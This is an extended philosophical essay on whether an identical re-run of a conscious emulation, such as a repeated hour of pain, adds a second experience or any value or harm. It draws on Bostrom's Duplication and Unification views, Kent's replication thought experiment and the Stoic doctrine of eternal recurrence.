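# Running the same conscious simulation again: whether an identical later run adds value or harm

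## What it means to run the same mind twice

A computer program that starts from the same stored state and receives the same inputs goes through the same steps every time. Suppose such a program were a conscious mind, and someone ran it this year and again next year, so that a whole life, or an hour of pain, happened again in every detail. Would the later run add anything good or bad to the world, and if so, for whom?

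A *run* here means one execution of a program, from a starting state to an end state, at a particular time and place. A *re-execution* is a later run of the same program with the same starting state and inputs, so every step matches the earlier run.

### States, inputs and a worked example

The *state* of a program is everything in the machine's memory that affects what the program does next. In a chess program, that includes the position on the board and whose turn it is. An *input* is anything that arrives from outside during the run, such as a keystroke or a clock reading. An update rule takes the current state and input and gives the next state. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report on what it would take to copy a brain into software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) write the rule as x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where x(t) is the state at step t and I is the input. A program is *deterministic*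 when its current state and input allow only one next state.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) uses a system small enough to work through by hand. Its state is two binary digits, x and y. At each step the new x is the old y, and the new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, called F, the system starts at S0 = 00 and receives the input 1 three times.

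| State | Run in 2030 | Run in 2130 | Run in 2130, second input changed to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| S1 = F(S0, first input) | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| S2 = F(S1, second input) | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| S3 = F(S2, third input) | 10 | 10 | 00 |

F does not depend on the date, so the hundred years between the runs make no difference to the result. Changing a single input does change the result, and from S2 onwards the run in the last column is different. A mind would need vastly more than two binary digits, but the reasoning does not depend on the size of the state.

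A *checkpoint* is a stored copy of the complete state, from which the program can start again. Someone who saved S1 in 2030 could load it in 2130, supply the remaining two inputs, and get S2 and S3 again. A *recording* is the stored sequence 00, 01, 11, 10, which a machine can read back without applying F. Both are files and are easy to confuse, but only a checkpoint lets the program continue differently if it gets different inputs.

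### From a brain to a program

The minds in this debate are usually *emulations*, programs that reproduce the workings of a particular brain closely enough that they are assumed to be the same kind of mind. Sandberg and Bostrom say that a simulation copies only a system's outward results, while an emulation also copies the internal causes that produce them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

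The state of such a program would be enormous. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, list ion concentrations, phosphorylation patterns (chemical tags on proteins) and receptor densities among the features of a brain's state. Sandberg and Bostrom add a simulated body and environment, which exchange signals with the brain model. A checkpoint of a run sealed off from the world would include all of this.

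No such simulation exists for a human being. The nearest thing is a model of the fruit fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues built in 2024 from a wiring map of 139,255 neurons. Each model neuron accumulates current, which slowly leaks away, and the neuron fires and resets when the current passes a threshold. The map supplies the connections and the number of contacts, but the modelers assumed the same threshold for every cell because nobody can measure thresholds cell by cell, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explains in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). In 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a fly brain model of this kind to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the stunts people then built on fly wiring maps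 and said flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

### What exact repetition requires

Copying the program and its starting state is easier than preventing unintended differences between the two runs.

Randomness is the most obvious reason two runs of the same program might differ. In a thought experiment on repeated lives, the physicist Adrian Kent avoids this by generating one random string in advance and using it in every run (Kent 2019, *Replication Ethics*). The string supplies any random numbers the emulations need, for example when the emulated people carry out quantum experiments. Inputs must match too, so if the program reads the clock or a sensor, someone has to log the values and feed them back at the same steps in later runs.

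The order of arithmetic matters too, because computers round their results. In the standard 64-bit format for decimal numbers, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 changes nothing, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Subtracting the large number afterward therefore gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. When many processors share a long sum, their partial results may arrive in a different order on each run, so an exact repeat needs a fixed order. A discrepancy in the last digit could also grow. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work in which a system of only three neurons becomes chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its state grow into large ones, and they think it very plausible that the brain contains such dynamics.

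These are engineering problems, and engineers have solved them for smaller programs. Some multiplayer strategy games keep distant computers synchronized by sending only the players' commands and having each machine compute the identical battle.

A program can also repeat its own earlier run digit for digit even if it is only a fair likeness of someone's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaos to make an emulation drift away from its biological original while still behaving as the original plausibly might. That drift does not prevent exact repetition, because the later run has to match only the earlier run.

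### What the argument takes for granted

The largest assumption is that each run is conscious. Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. This supports part of the assumption, but it doesn't establish that any given program would be conscious. Kanai and Ma argue only that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal and computational organisation, a computer that truly has that organisation is also conscious.

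*Killing Science Fiction* (2019) argues that conscious states cannot recur. It compares a body that has lived through a stretch of experience with a newly assembled body in exactly the state the first one ended in. The paper treats the two as the same person, who then both has and has not had the experience, which is absurd. The argument depends heavily on calling them the same person, and someone who says they are two people who differ only in their history avoids the contradiction. Still, if the paper were right, there would be no repeated experiences to evaluate, so the debate about their value has to set its argument aside.

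If consciousness follows from physical processes, it is hard to see how a repeat could feel any different. Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, states this as a "repetition theorem": a system that goes through identical changes, from the same initial state and with the same stimuli, gives rise to the same subjective experience each time, because an earlier run has no way to block or alter a later one. Salom goes on to doubt the premise that consciousness follows from physical processes, and uses the theorem as a step towards concluding that classical physics probably cannot account for consciousness. "The same experience" could mean one experience or two exactly alike.

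Two more assumptions simplify the case. The first is that no run includes any memory or foreknowledge of another. This adds little, since the runs share a starting state and the later run receives no input that the earlier one didn't. The second is that the runs affect nothing outside themselves, which is a substantive restriction because it removes every practical reason for running the program again.

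### Kent's thought experiment

Alice, Bob and a number of others are 21 years old and terminally ill with a disease that has ravaged their bodies but left their brains intact. There is just time to scan their brains before they die. Afterwards an emulation can carry on each life from the age of 21. Everyone on the list is equally admirable and would have an equally valuable emulated life. Whoever is in charge has four choices:

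- emulate the same life of Alice N times in parallel, on different computers running simultaneously;
- emulate the same life of Alice N times in series, one run after another;
- emulate N different lives of N different people in parallel;
- emulate N different lives of N different people in series.

If N is 3 and each emulated life lasts 60 years, the parallel options finish after 60 years and the series options after 180. Kent puts the serial runs on one computer but says the choice of machine does not matter to his argument.

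Most of Kent's further stipulations rule out irrelevant reasons for preferring one option. A life spent alone would be miserable, so Alice gets a simulated world in which she seems to meet other people. Some readers may object that a life so deceived has no value, or that nobody can fake other people's company without emulating them too, so Kent lets "Alice" stand for a whole community, over many generations if necessary. No outsider observes the emulations, and nothing they do affects the outside world. Every run is also certain to finish, since otherwise the parallel options would have the advantage of finishing before some catastrophe. Kent also assumes that the emulations are conscious and that each emulation of Alice really is Alice, though he grants that a human identity might be impossible to copy, as an unknown quantum state is.

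The only remaining reason to run a simulation is that the lives in it are good in themselves. If each life has value V and values simply add up, N runs of Alice and N different people are both worth N × V, but running Alice takes fewer resources, because one scan and one round of software optimisation serve for all the runs. Many people will feel that this reasoning is wrong, and Kent names two forms of that reaction. *Replication inferiority* is the view that N identical lives are worth less than N different ones, and *replication futility* is the view that repeating a life adds no value.

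The four options differ in whose life is run and when, so comparing Alice in parallel with Alice in series isolates the effect of time. Kent considers running Alice only once separately, when he discusses futility. A single re-execution corresponds to Alice in series with N equal to 2. Kent stipulates that all the lives are good, so what holds for a repeated happy life may not hold for a repeated pain.

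### What re-execution is not

Current software offers several operations that look like running a mind again, though none is necessarily a re-execution. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a system for exploring policies with simulated populations of language-model agents. After every completed round, the system saves summary snapshots and the exact working state, including each agent's prompt history. A user can load an old simulation as a frozen recap or as a live copy that continues from the saved round. The user can also fork it, which copies the history up to a chosen round and continues from there as a new simulation.

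Resuming a paused simulation from where it stopped repeats nothing. If it stops at round 10 and resumes there a year later, each round still happens only once. The gap itself might matter for a mind. Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, argues that a brain brought to a complete stop and then restarted would host a new consciousness, not the old one. Even if he is right, no experience has occurred twice. Repetition begins only when someone loads a checkpoint from before the point the run had reached and supplies the same inputs again.

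A fork will usually diverge from its parent. The two share a past, but a different input gives the copy different experiences from then on, as in the last column of the table above. These experiences are new, and they may be good or bad for the same reasons as any others. Divergence comes in degrees. A run could differ from its predecessor by only a slightly different shade of red, so any view about exact repeats should also cover runs that are almost identical.

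Stories about people trapped in a repeating day also differ from re-execution, because the hero remembers the earlier rounds. Memory is part of the state, so each later round starts from a different state, and the hero's boredom, dread or growing skill depends on that difference. In a re-execution the subject has no memories of earlier runs, so a pain is as surprising in the thousandth run as it was in the first.

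Reading back a recording involves no computation of the recorded steps. Kanai and Ma describe a "trace player", which stores the outputs that a system gave on one occasion and displays them in order. Along that one history, an observer cannot tell the player from the real system. But if an input changes, the player continues with the old list, where the real system would have taken a different path. On their definition, a device performs a computation only if it would also respond correctly to other inputs and disturbances, so the player does not qualify. A re-execution does qualify, because it follows the old path exactly by applying the rule and would have left that path had anything been different. Whether a read-back could still carry some moral weight is a separate question, which becomes pressing when the recording is of someone suffering.

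### Four separate questions

Suppose the run in 2030 contained an hour of severe pain, and in 2130 somebody proposes to run it again.

Suppose a machine ran a conscious simulation in 2030 and would run it again, identically, in 2130. These physical facts are not in dispute, but they leave open how many experiences there would be. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states give rise to one experience or to two that are indistinguishable from the inside. He calls the view that there are two *Duplication* and the view that there is one *Unification*. Counting experiences is separate from counting people. Bostrom notes that one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might literally share one.

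Someone could accept that the pain in 2130 would be a second experience and still deny that it makes the world any worse. Kent makes the same point about good lives, arguing that a person can consistently believe that every run of Alice has its own experiences and that repeating them is worthless. But if there is only one experience however often the program runs, it is difficult to say what a re-run could have added.

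Whether an extra run makes the universe better is a separate question from whether it benefits the person being simulated. A billion copies of one life might make a poorer universe than a billion different lives, but that doesn't tell us whether the extra runs benefit Alice, who enjoys each one as if it were her only one. The distinction is sharper with pain, because if somebody in 2130 has a very bad hour, it doesn't help them that the world is no worse.

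Whoever decides in 2130 whether to run the simulation again will probably have to do so without having settled these questions. They can't undo the hour in 2030 and can only decide whether to risk another. Someone who thinks Unification is more likely than not, but is far from certain, could still refuse, because the rerun would add another hour of agony if Unification is false, and refusing loses nothing when the run has no effect on anything outside it.

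## Whether the second run is a second experience

Even if both runs are conscious, there may be two experiences or only one. Anna and Maria can each have a brother who is the same man. Similarly, the runs in 2030 and 2130 each have an experience, but it could be the same one.

Everyone in this debate accepts that the two runs involve exactly the same kind of experience. They disagree about whether the runs produce two separate experiences, just as two identical copies of a newspaper are separate objects, or only one.

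### Duplication and Unification

Bostrom states the two views for a pair of brains that match down to the last atom, each of which would have an experience if the other did not exist. His examples include a brain that existed millions of years ago, so the views cover brains at different times. For the runs in 2030 and 2130 they come to this:

- Under Duplication there are two streams of experience, exactly alike, one for each run.
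- Under Unification there is one stream of experience, and both runs give rise to it, a century apart.

According to Unification, the later run does not add to the number of experiences, but the simulated person is still conscious during it. The experience belongs no more to the first run than to the second.

A physicalist might say that once we have fully described the machines, whether we count one experience or two is just a choice of words. Bostrom replies that the two views imply opposite choices for someone deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain, and no convention about words can settle what that person should do. Logic doesn't easily settle the question either, because philosophers dispute the principle that things alike in every respect are one thing.

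### Pain, infinity and evidence

Bostrom has three main arguments for Duplication. The first is about the brain in pain:

1. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain does not increase the amount of painful experience.
2. If the copy does not increase the amount of painful experience, nobody has a reason based on suffering to refrain from making it.
3. There is a strong reason of that kind to refrain.
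4. So Unification is false.

The argument depends most on premise 3. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torture would be less wrong, or not wrong at all, because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere. Most people will agree, but their convictions about torture come from cases in which, so far as anybody knew, the victim had no copy. Someone who thinks a repeated pain adds nothing bad, even if it is a second experience, will reject the premise. Bostrom also draws a conclusion about what exists from claims about what we ought to do. He acknowledges this, and suggests that the consequences for ethics and evidence are part of what Duplication means.

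His second argument comes from cosmology. The universe is quite likely infinite, with infinitely many galaxies, and random local processes have some tiny chance of assembling a human brain in any given state. If so, every possible human brain state exists somewhere, with probability one, whatever anyone does. Under Unification, every possible human experience would then exist exactly once, and no action could create or prevent any of them. It would follow that nobody could cause pain, which Bostrom considers absurd.

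Even if the universe turns out to be finite, a view on which the harm in torture depends on the universe's size is peculiar. Duplication doesn't solve every problem an infinite universe raises. If infinitely many brains are in this exact agony, one more leaves the total infinite, so an ethics that only adds up totals has a problem whether or not we accept duplication. But duplication does preserve the fact that a pain exists here that would otherwise not have existed.

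The third argument is that Unification undermines ordinary evidence in a universe where every possible observation occurs. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In such a universe, some unlucky observers measure 3.1 instead. Suppose there is one of them for every billion who measure 2.7. Under Duplication, misleading experiences are then a billion times rarer than accurate ones, which explains why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. Under Unification, we count each distinguishable experience only once. If each reading can be experienced in a million distinguishable ways, the two counts are equal, and they would also be equal if the true temperature were 3.1. Even if the counts differed, they would not change with the true temperature, so they could not explain why a reading of 2.7 is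 good evidence.

A defender of Unification could weigh evidence by counting physical realizations instead of experiences. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, proposes deriving the probabilities of observations by counting how often physical systems implement a computation. The defender could adopt that rule and still hold that all the implementations share one experience, but would then have to explain why the number of implementations should affect what anyone expects to see. Bostrom expects such fixes to be less natural than accepting Duplication, and he seems right about this.

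### A pinprick today and a million years ago

Bostrom writes that if Unification were true, a person's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that exists nowhere else in space or time. It might stop at 10:34, when it enters a sequence of states that another brain has already gone through, perhaps in a distant galaxy or millions of years ago. It would therefore be uncertain whether sticking a needle in the person's finger creates a pain.

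Suppose someone's brain state after a pinprick at noon today matches that of a brain that existed a million years ago. Under Duplication there are two pains, while under Unification there is only one, so today's pinprick adds none. By the same reasoning, the ancient pinprick added none either, given that today's was going to happen. Each could be excused on the grounds that the other happens, even though the pain would not exist if neither did.

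In a familiar case with this structure, two arsonists each throw a match into a barn, and either match would have burned it down. We can hold both arsonists jointly responsible, and a defender of Unification can say the same about the people who give the pinpricks. But joint blame doesn't give the person holding the needle today a reason to put it down, since nobody can now prevent the ancient pain.

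Bostrom's word "produce" is a little unfair to Unification. A defender of the view can say that the brain is still having an experience at 10:34, one that another brain also had. But Unification still has the odd consequence that a pinprick's effect on how much pain exists depends on events with no causal connection to it. Some facts do depend on unconnected events, such as whether a runner has set a record, which depends on races run elsewhere and long ago. To most people, though, a pain seems to depend on what is going on in the head of whoever feels it.

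### The case for one experience

Bostrom found only one explicit published opinion on the question, and it favored Unification. In *One Self*, Zuboff imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. A scientist feeds both the same signals, so each has the experience of reading the same page. He then swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other, so quickly that it doesn't affect the brain activity. It is natural to think that you stay where you are, and the same is true when he swaps the second, third and fourth quarters.

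After four swaps, then, you haven't moved, but all of your original brain matter is at the other end of the table. If the scientist had instead picked up both brains and exchanged them, the matter would be arranged in the same way, but you would have moved. The two outcomes differ only in their history, and Zuboff finds it implausible that history alone could determine which subject is on the left. He concludes that there was only ever one subject, having one experience in both brains.

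Bostrom answers that each lump of brain matter has an experience at every moment of the procedure. There are two streams of experience throughout, whether we say that the brains changed places or that they stayed put and traded material. This seems right. If two choirs exchanged singers one at a time until nobody could say which choir was which, there would still have been two choirs singing the whole time. Similarly, swapping brain matter makes it hard to say which stream continues which, but it doesn't reduce the number of streams.

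Zuboff's better argument compares an experience to a novel. A novel exists as long as at least one copy does, and printing another copy of *Huckleberry Finn* doesn't create a second novel or a second Huck. He thinks the same is true of experiences, and he extends this to time, writing that an experience "must be a universal across times as well as across brains". On his view, if a meteorite killed you while you were reading a sentence and a duplicate brain carried on reading, billions of years earlier or later, your reading would continue, because the interval would make no difference to how it felt.

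An experience is at least as much like a performance as like a novel, since it takes place at a time and somebody undergoes it. An orchestra that plays the same symphony on Friday and Saturday gives two performances. Nobody would feel the interval between the runs, but that shows only that the experiences match in quality, which both sides accept. Since nobody can swap quarters of a brain in 2030 with quarters of a brain in 2130, the argument for runs in sequence depends entirely on the comparison with the novel.

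Zuboff also argues from probability. On the usual view, your existence depended on one particular sperm cell out of some 200 million, and on similar luck in every generation of your ancestors. You needed no such luck if the particular matter is irrelevant to who you are, so he infers that the matter is irrelevant. But this argument is about persons, so someone could accept it, say that one person has both experiences, and still count them as two experiences.

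Kent describes a shorter argument for Unification. If only the functional side of information processing defines consciousness, then no fact about the physical machinery, including how many times the processing occurs, should affect the nature of the experience. He sees no compelling reason to accept this for copies separated in space but reject it for copies separated in time.

The weak step is inferring the number of experiences from the nature of an experience. Two pocket calculators that each add 17 and 25 do the same sum, but there are two additions. A functionalist can say that the kind of processing determines the kind of experience, and that the number of times the processing occurs determines the number of experiences. This requires a way to count occurrences, which Kent points out is hard, because we could mentally divide each wire of a computer lengthwise and describe the one machine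 as several running in parallel.

### Machines that do everything twice

Some real computers perform every computation twice for reliability. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, use them to test how we should count simulated observers. If the doubled machine counts as two, a customer who pays for reliability also doubles the agony of anyone suffering in the simulation. Schneider and Olum question why this engineering choice should matter to a philosopher. The count may also exceed two, because every operation in an ordinary computer already moves many electrons.

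Schneider and Olum find that counting identical simulations as one observer is worse than counting them separately. Suppose there are ten groups of 100 simulations. The simulations within a group are identical, and each group has bet on a different horse in a ten-horse race. If each group counts as one observer, each observer should give herself a 1 in 10 chance of winning. After the race, the program makes a tiny change to each of the 100 winning simulations, so that no two of them match. There are now 100 winners and 9 losers, so each observer, before seeing the result, should be about 92% confident (100/109) that she has won, though nothing about the race has changed. Schneider and Olum therefore go back to counting duplicates separately.

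In their example, the simulated person is never aware of the changes, so a defender of Unification who identifies experiences by how they feel can say that the hundred winners still share one experience. This reply fails once the changes are just noticeable. If each winner briefly sees a slightly different shade of red, there are a hundred different experiences and the figure is 92% again.

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson imagines a computer that simulates a brain three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors. He asks whether this creates three copies of the person's consciousness, and whether it matters if the copies are on different planets or in different centuries. A single processor could run the three simulations one after another and store the results for the vote. If no errors occurred, the second and third runs would be exact re-executions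 of the first.

### The split wire

Bostrom, having accepted Duplication, asks at what point one experience becomes two. He takes a computer made of copper wires that is running a conscious program, and changes it in stages:

1. Current flows along a wire in the usual way.
2. Someone imagines a plane that divides the wire lengthwise. No current happens to cross it.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into that plane.
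4. Someone cuts through the insulation, carries the two halves far apart, and adjusts the power so that each computer has the original current and voltage.

Once every wire, memory register and logic gate has been treated the same way, there are two computers running the same program. Under Duplication, one stream of experience has become two. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and the last stage only separates two things that already work independently, so the doubling must happen when the insulation goes in.

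The insulation changes what *would* happen under other conditions. Before it is added, if something blocked the upper half of the wire, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half, so the halves act as one computer. Afterward, current can no longer cross between the halves, and if the two computers received different inputs, their computations would diverge. Bostrom concludes that dependencies of this kind seem crucial to telling minds apart.

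This offers a reply to Kent's subdivided wires, since halves that we only imagine to be separate cannot act independently. The same goes for the many electrons in one wire. For Aaronson's computer, the answer depends on when it votes on the three results. If it compares them only at the end, each run could have diverged from the others, and there are three streams. If it votes after every step and loads the winning state into all three processors, no run can diverge for more than a step, and the machine looks more like one computer with triplicate parts.

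The rule's drawback is that it makes the number of experiences depend on things that never happen. As long as nothing blocks a wire, the current follows the same course with or without the insulation. Percy and Gomez-Emilsson (2022), in *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, illustrate this with a computer built from water-based logic gates. Flipping a switch slices every gate and connection in half, leaving two identical computers, and flipping it back joins them again. On Bostrom's rule, dividing the computer while its program is in pain doubles the pain, even though the amount of water stays the same.

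*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies objections to digital consciousness and includes this problem among them. One could therefore respond to the switch by doubting that computers are conscious. But that drops the assumption that each run is conscious, so it doesn't help decide between Duplication and Unification.

### Fractions of an experience

If someone insulates one component at a time, larger and larger fragments of the experience come to exist twice, and each duplicated fragment is complete. Bostrom finds this unproblematic. The harder case is when someone inserts a leaky sheet everywhere and gradually thickens it. He models the leak as a device that lets a signal cross with probability P. At P = 1 there is one computer, and at P = 0 there are two. For values in between, he suggests there might be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78.

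Bostrom reaches the same result with a single unreliable computer. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output with probability 0.99. The chance of no error in a thousand gate operations is about 1 in 23,000, but occasionally the computer will go through exactly the right states. If its gates were perfectly reliable, it would have run the program, whereas if they gave random outputs, it would only have mimicked the program by chance. Bostrom thinks a sharp boundary between these cases would be arbitrary, so the quantity of experience should fall smoothly as the gates become less reliable, perhaps to 0.85 of a stream.

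A fractional pain in this sense feels exactly the same as a whole one, but there is less of it, in the way that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have exactly the same headache. The puzzle arises even for one computer with no duplicate, so it is not a problem specific to Duplication. Bostrom concedes that we could instead call the number indeterminate, and treats fractions as a way of making the idea of a mind more precise.

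In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) defend the broader claim that the number of conscious subjects need not be a determinate whole number. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the warmth of tea and the taste of the cake in it. They distinguish an intermediate count, such as exactly 0.3589, from an indeterminate one, where there is no fact about whether the answer is, say, one or two.

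Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that if a surgeon joined two brains one nerve connection at a time until they formed a single mind, either one tiny connection would turn two subjects into one, or there would be cases in between. They find the sudden jump hard to believe. They answer the objection that nobody can imagine half-joined experiences by saying that the demand to imagine them is contradictory, because it requires a single unified experience of something that isn't unified.

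They are cautious about fractions, since it's not obvious why a system would count as 0.8 of a subject rather than some other amount. So they support Bostrom's view that the change is gradual more than his specific numbers. Their definition also doesn't settle the choice between Duplication and Unification. Nobody feels the pain of 2030 together with the pain of 2130, but the dispute is over whether those are two pains or one.

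### Insulation between runs in sequence

A sheet of insulation can't separate two runs on one processor, because both use the same wires. But we can still ask whether one run would have been unaffected if something had happened differently in the other.

The two-digit program from the first section went through the states 00, 01, 11 and 10. If a fault in 2030 had turned the 11 into 10, that run would have ended at 00. The run in 2130, starting from the stored 00 with the stored inputs, would still have gone through 11 and ended at 10. Loading the starting state serves the same purpose as the insulation, because it erases whatever the earlier run left in memory. No barrier is needed in the other direction, since nothing anyone does in 2130 can alter the run in 2030.

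The runs' common cause does not show that they are a single experience. Both runs would have been different if someone had stored a different starting state. Similarly, two students' answers would both change if the teacher set a different exam, but they would still be two sets of answers.

Duplication may not even require the two runs to be fully independent. Tuesday's headache is a second headache even if it involves the same neurons as Monday's and is partly caused by it. In the wire without insulation, the two halves back each other up in doing one job, but a run that begins in 2130 cannot back up a run that ended in 2030. So if Duplication is right about two computers side by side, it is hard to see why using one processor twice would reduce the count to one.

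The answer is less clear when one set of chips alternates between several programs, switching after each step. Clusters that run language models often interweave the computations for many chat responses in this way. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, argues that if such computations would be conscious when run in isolation, it is coherent to hold either that there can be many minds in the cluster or that there is at most one. He finds no clear way to decide between these views. Bostrom's test favors the many-minds view, provided that each program keeps its own stored state and changing one state does not affect the others.

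A quantum computer may run a subroutine forward and then backward to clear away leftover data. Aaronson asks what happens if the subroutine simulates a brain. Does the person have the same thoughts a second time during the backward pass, or no thoughts at all, because the two passes cancel out? The backward pass takes the steps in reverse order and starts from the state the forward pass left, with no reset in between, so it isn't a re-execution.

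A later run can also be only partly independent of an earlier one. Suppose that at each step in 2130 the machine either computes the next state or, with probability q, copies it from a recording of the run in 2030. At q = 0 the machine re-executes the simulation, and at q = 1 it only reads back the recording. Anyone who thinks that the first produces a full experience and the second produces none must say what happens in between. One answer is Bostrom's view that there can be a fractional number of experiences. Schneider and Olum cast further doubt on the boundary by describing a machine that copies each state from another computer and then computes the same state anyway. The computation writes into memory the digits that are already there, and they can't see why that should make the difference between an observer and a mere copy.

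## Eternal recurrence and whether an exact repeat is a second occurrence

When someone reruns a 2030 simulation in 2130, the world around it has changed. In *eternal recurrence*, which philosophers have debated for much longer, the whole history of the universe repeats exactly and without end, so there is nothing outside it that could differ between repeats. It is therefore hard to say what makes a repeat a second occurrence rather than the original described twice.

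### A line and a circle

"The same events happen again" can mean two things. If time is a line, it means that one history ends and a matching history follows, so a battle exactly like Austerlitz takes place ages after the original. If time is a closed circle, the battle of Austerlitz happens only once, and anyone who traced events forward from it would eventually arrive back at that very battle.

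If time is circular, a toothache on the circle happens only once, although people often picture circular time as endless repetition. A runner can complete ten laps of a track because each lap happens at a different time. For history to go around ten times, there would have to be a further time in which to count the laps, and then the circle would not be all the time there is.

Circular time also makes "before" and "after" hard to apply. Schapiro (2026) points out in *Eternal Recurrence and the Identity of Indiscernibles* that the Atlanta Olympics came before the Tokyo games of 2020, but on a circle they also come after them, much as Tokyo is both east and west of London. The classicist Jonathan Barnes thought this ruled out a circular reading of the ancient theories, because in those theories the end of one world has to cause the start of the next. If neither comes first, it is unclear how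 one could cause the other.

Eudemus of Rhodes, a pupil of Aristotle, saw how easily the idea of exact repeats in linear time turns into the idea of circular time. He noted that "the same" has several senses. Each spring is the same kind of season as the last, but it is a different spring. Some Pythagoreans held that the same individual things return. In that case, Eudemus told his listeners, he would be talking to them again, staff in hand, while they sat there, and it would be plausible to say that the time was the same too. If every individual and every event is the same, nothing seems to make the occasion a later one.

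The inference from the same things recurring to the same time recurring depends on a theory of time. Salles, Araiza and Molina (2002), in *Ortodoxia y heterodoxia en la idea estoica del eterno retorno*, trace this theory to Aristotle, who held that time doesn't pass unless something changes. Someone who thinks time passes even when nothing changes can accept that everything in the later world is the same and still call that world later.

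### Which Socrates comes back?

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, taught as part of their physics that the world repeats. According to Nemesius, a Christian bishop who described their view centuries later, they believed that fire consumes the world when the planets return to their original positions. The world then forms again, and Socrates and Plato live again among the same friends and fellow citizens and suffer the same things, in a cycle that repeats forever.

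Salles and his co-authors explain that Zeno wanted the return to be exact because he believed that providence arranges the world in the best possible way. A world that differed from this one would be worse, so providence would not produce it. Aristotle had already mocked this kind of plan, saying that a god who destroyed the world to build an equally good one would be like a child knocking down sandcastles to rebuild them.

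The Stoics disagreed among themselves about whether the man who returns is Socrates:

| Who returns | What differs between cycles | Probable supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates himself | Nothing | Zeno, and later Chrysippus |
| Another man, indistinguishable from Socrates | Only which man he is | Cleanthes |
| Socrates himself | Small details, such as freckles | Later Stoics whose names are lost |

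Cleanthes, who led the Stoic school after Zeno, taught that a person's soul outlives the body but perishes in the fire that ends the world. If the soul makes Socrates who he is, the man in the next world must be somebody else. Salles and colleagues infer from this that Cleanthes originated the replica view, though no surviving text says so. Origen, a Christian critic, found the replicas baffling because he couldn't see how the world could be the same, with no individual differing from his predecessor, if the things in it were not the same things.

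Chrysippus, the school's next head, probably replied that each individual has a quality of its own that makes it that individual. All qualities return in the next cycle, so Socrates's own quality returns, and Socrates with it. But this assumes that having that quality is enough to make a man Socrates. A follower of Cleanthes can defend the replica view by denying this, while agreeing that every quality returns. Chrysippus needs the further claim that two individuals can never share all their qualities.

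Chrysippus may also have had a moral motive for bringing back the same people in each cycle. Salles and his co-authors conjecture that he thought it would be unfair to blame Socrates's accusers in this cycle if they had to accuse Socrates because other people did so in the last one. They suggest that he restored the original accusers so that they would be guilty. If he did argue this way, it is not obvious that it helps, because the accusers in this cycle have no more choice about repeating their own past acts than about repeating someone else's.

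The dispute is about how many men there are, but one man can do the same thing twice. If Socrates himself returns, he might drink the hemlock on two occasions. Showing that he drinks it only once requires a principle that applies to events and times as well as to people.

### From matching cycles to one cycle

The *identity of indiscernibles* is the principle that if x and y have all the same properties, they are one thing. The reverse, that a single thing shares all its properties with itself, is not in dispute. The principle would be trivial if "being identical to x" counted as a property, because only x has it. So the interesting version covers only qualities and relations that we can describe without naming a particular thing, such as being round, or being a mile from something round.

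The Stoics relied on the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that no two distinct things are exactly alike, long before Leibniz made it famous. They believed that no two grains of wheat had ever been exactly alike, though their critics questioned whether they could seriously believe this.

Applied to a perfectly repeating cosmos, the argument runs:

1. Any two cycles match in everything that exists and happens in them.
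2. A stretch of time is nothing apart from what exists and happens in it, so the cycles don't differ in their dates.
3. Every cycle has endlessly many matching cycles before it and endlessly many after it, so they don't differ in their place in the series.
4. Things that match in all their qualities and relations are one thing.
5. So there is only one cycle.

Premise 3 restricts the argument to a series with no beginning or end. If history happened exactly twice, the two cycles would differ because only one would have a successor. If the series had a first cycle but no last one, the cycles would still differ in their number of predecessors.

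In 1978, Barnes made a version of the argument against the Stoics, using the claim about time in premise 2. He thought it explained why some Stoics let small details, such as freckles, vary between cycles. With such a difference, the cycles are no longer indiscernible, so there can be more than one. Salles and his co-authors agree about the motive but think that the orthodox Stoics could avoid the argument's conclusion.

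The philosopher Max Black raised a famous objection to premise 4 in a dialogue published in 1952. He described a universe that contains nothing but two exactly similar iron spheres. Each is the same distance from a sphere just like itself, and there is no observer or landmark to distinguish them by position. The spheres share every quality and relation, yet there seem to be two. If such a universe is possible, indiscernible things need not be identical.

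We can imagine an otherwise empty universe in which identical flashes of light alternate with darkness, with no first or last flash. Each flash has the same past and future as every other. It seems there could still be many distinct flashes, and if so, there could also be many identical cycles of history.

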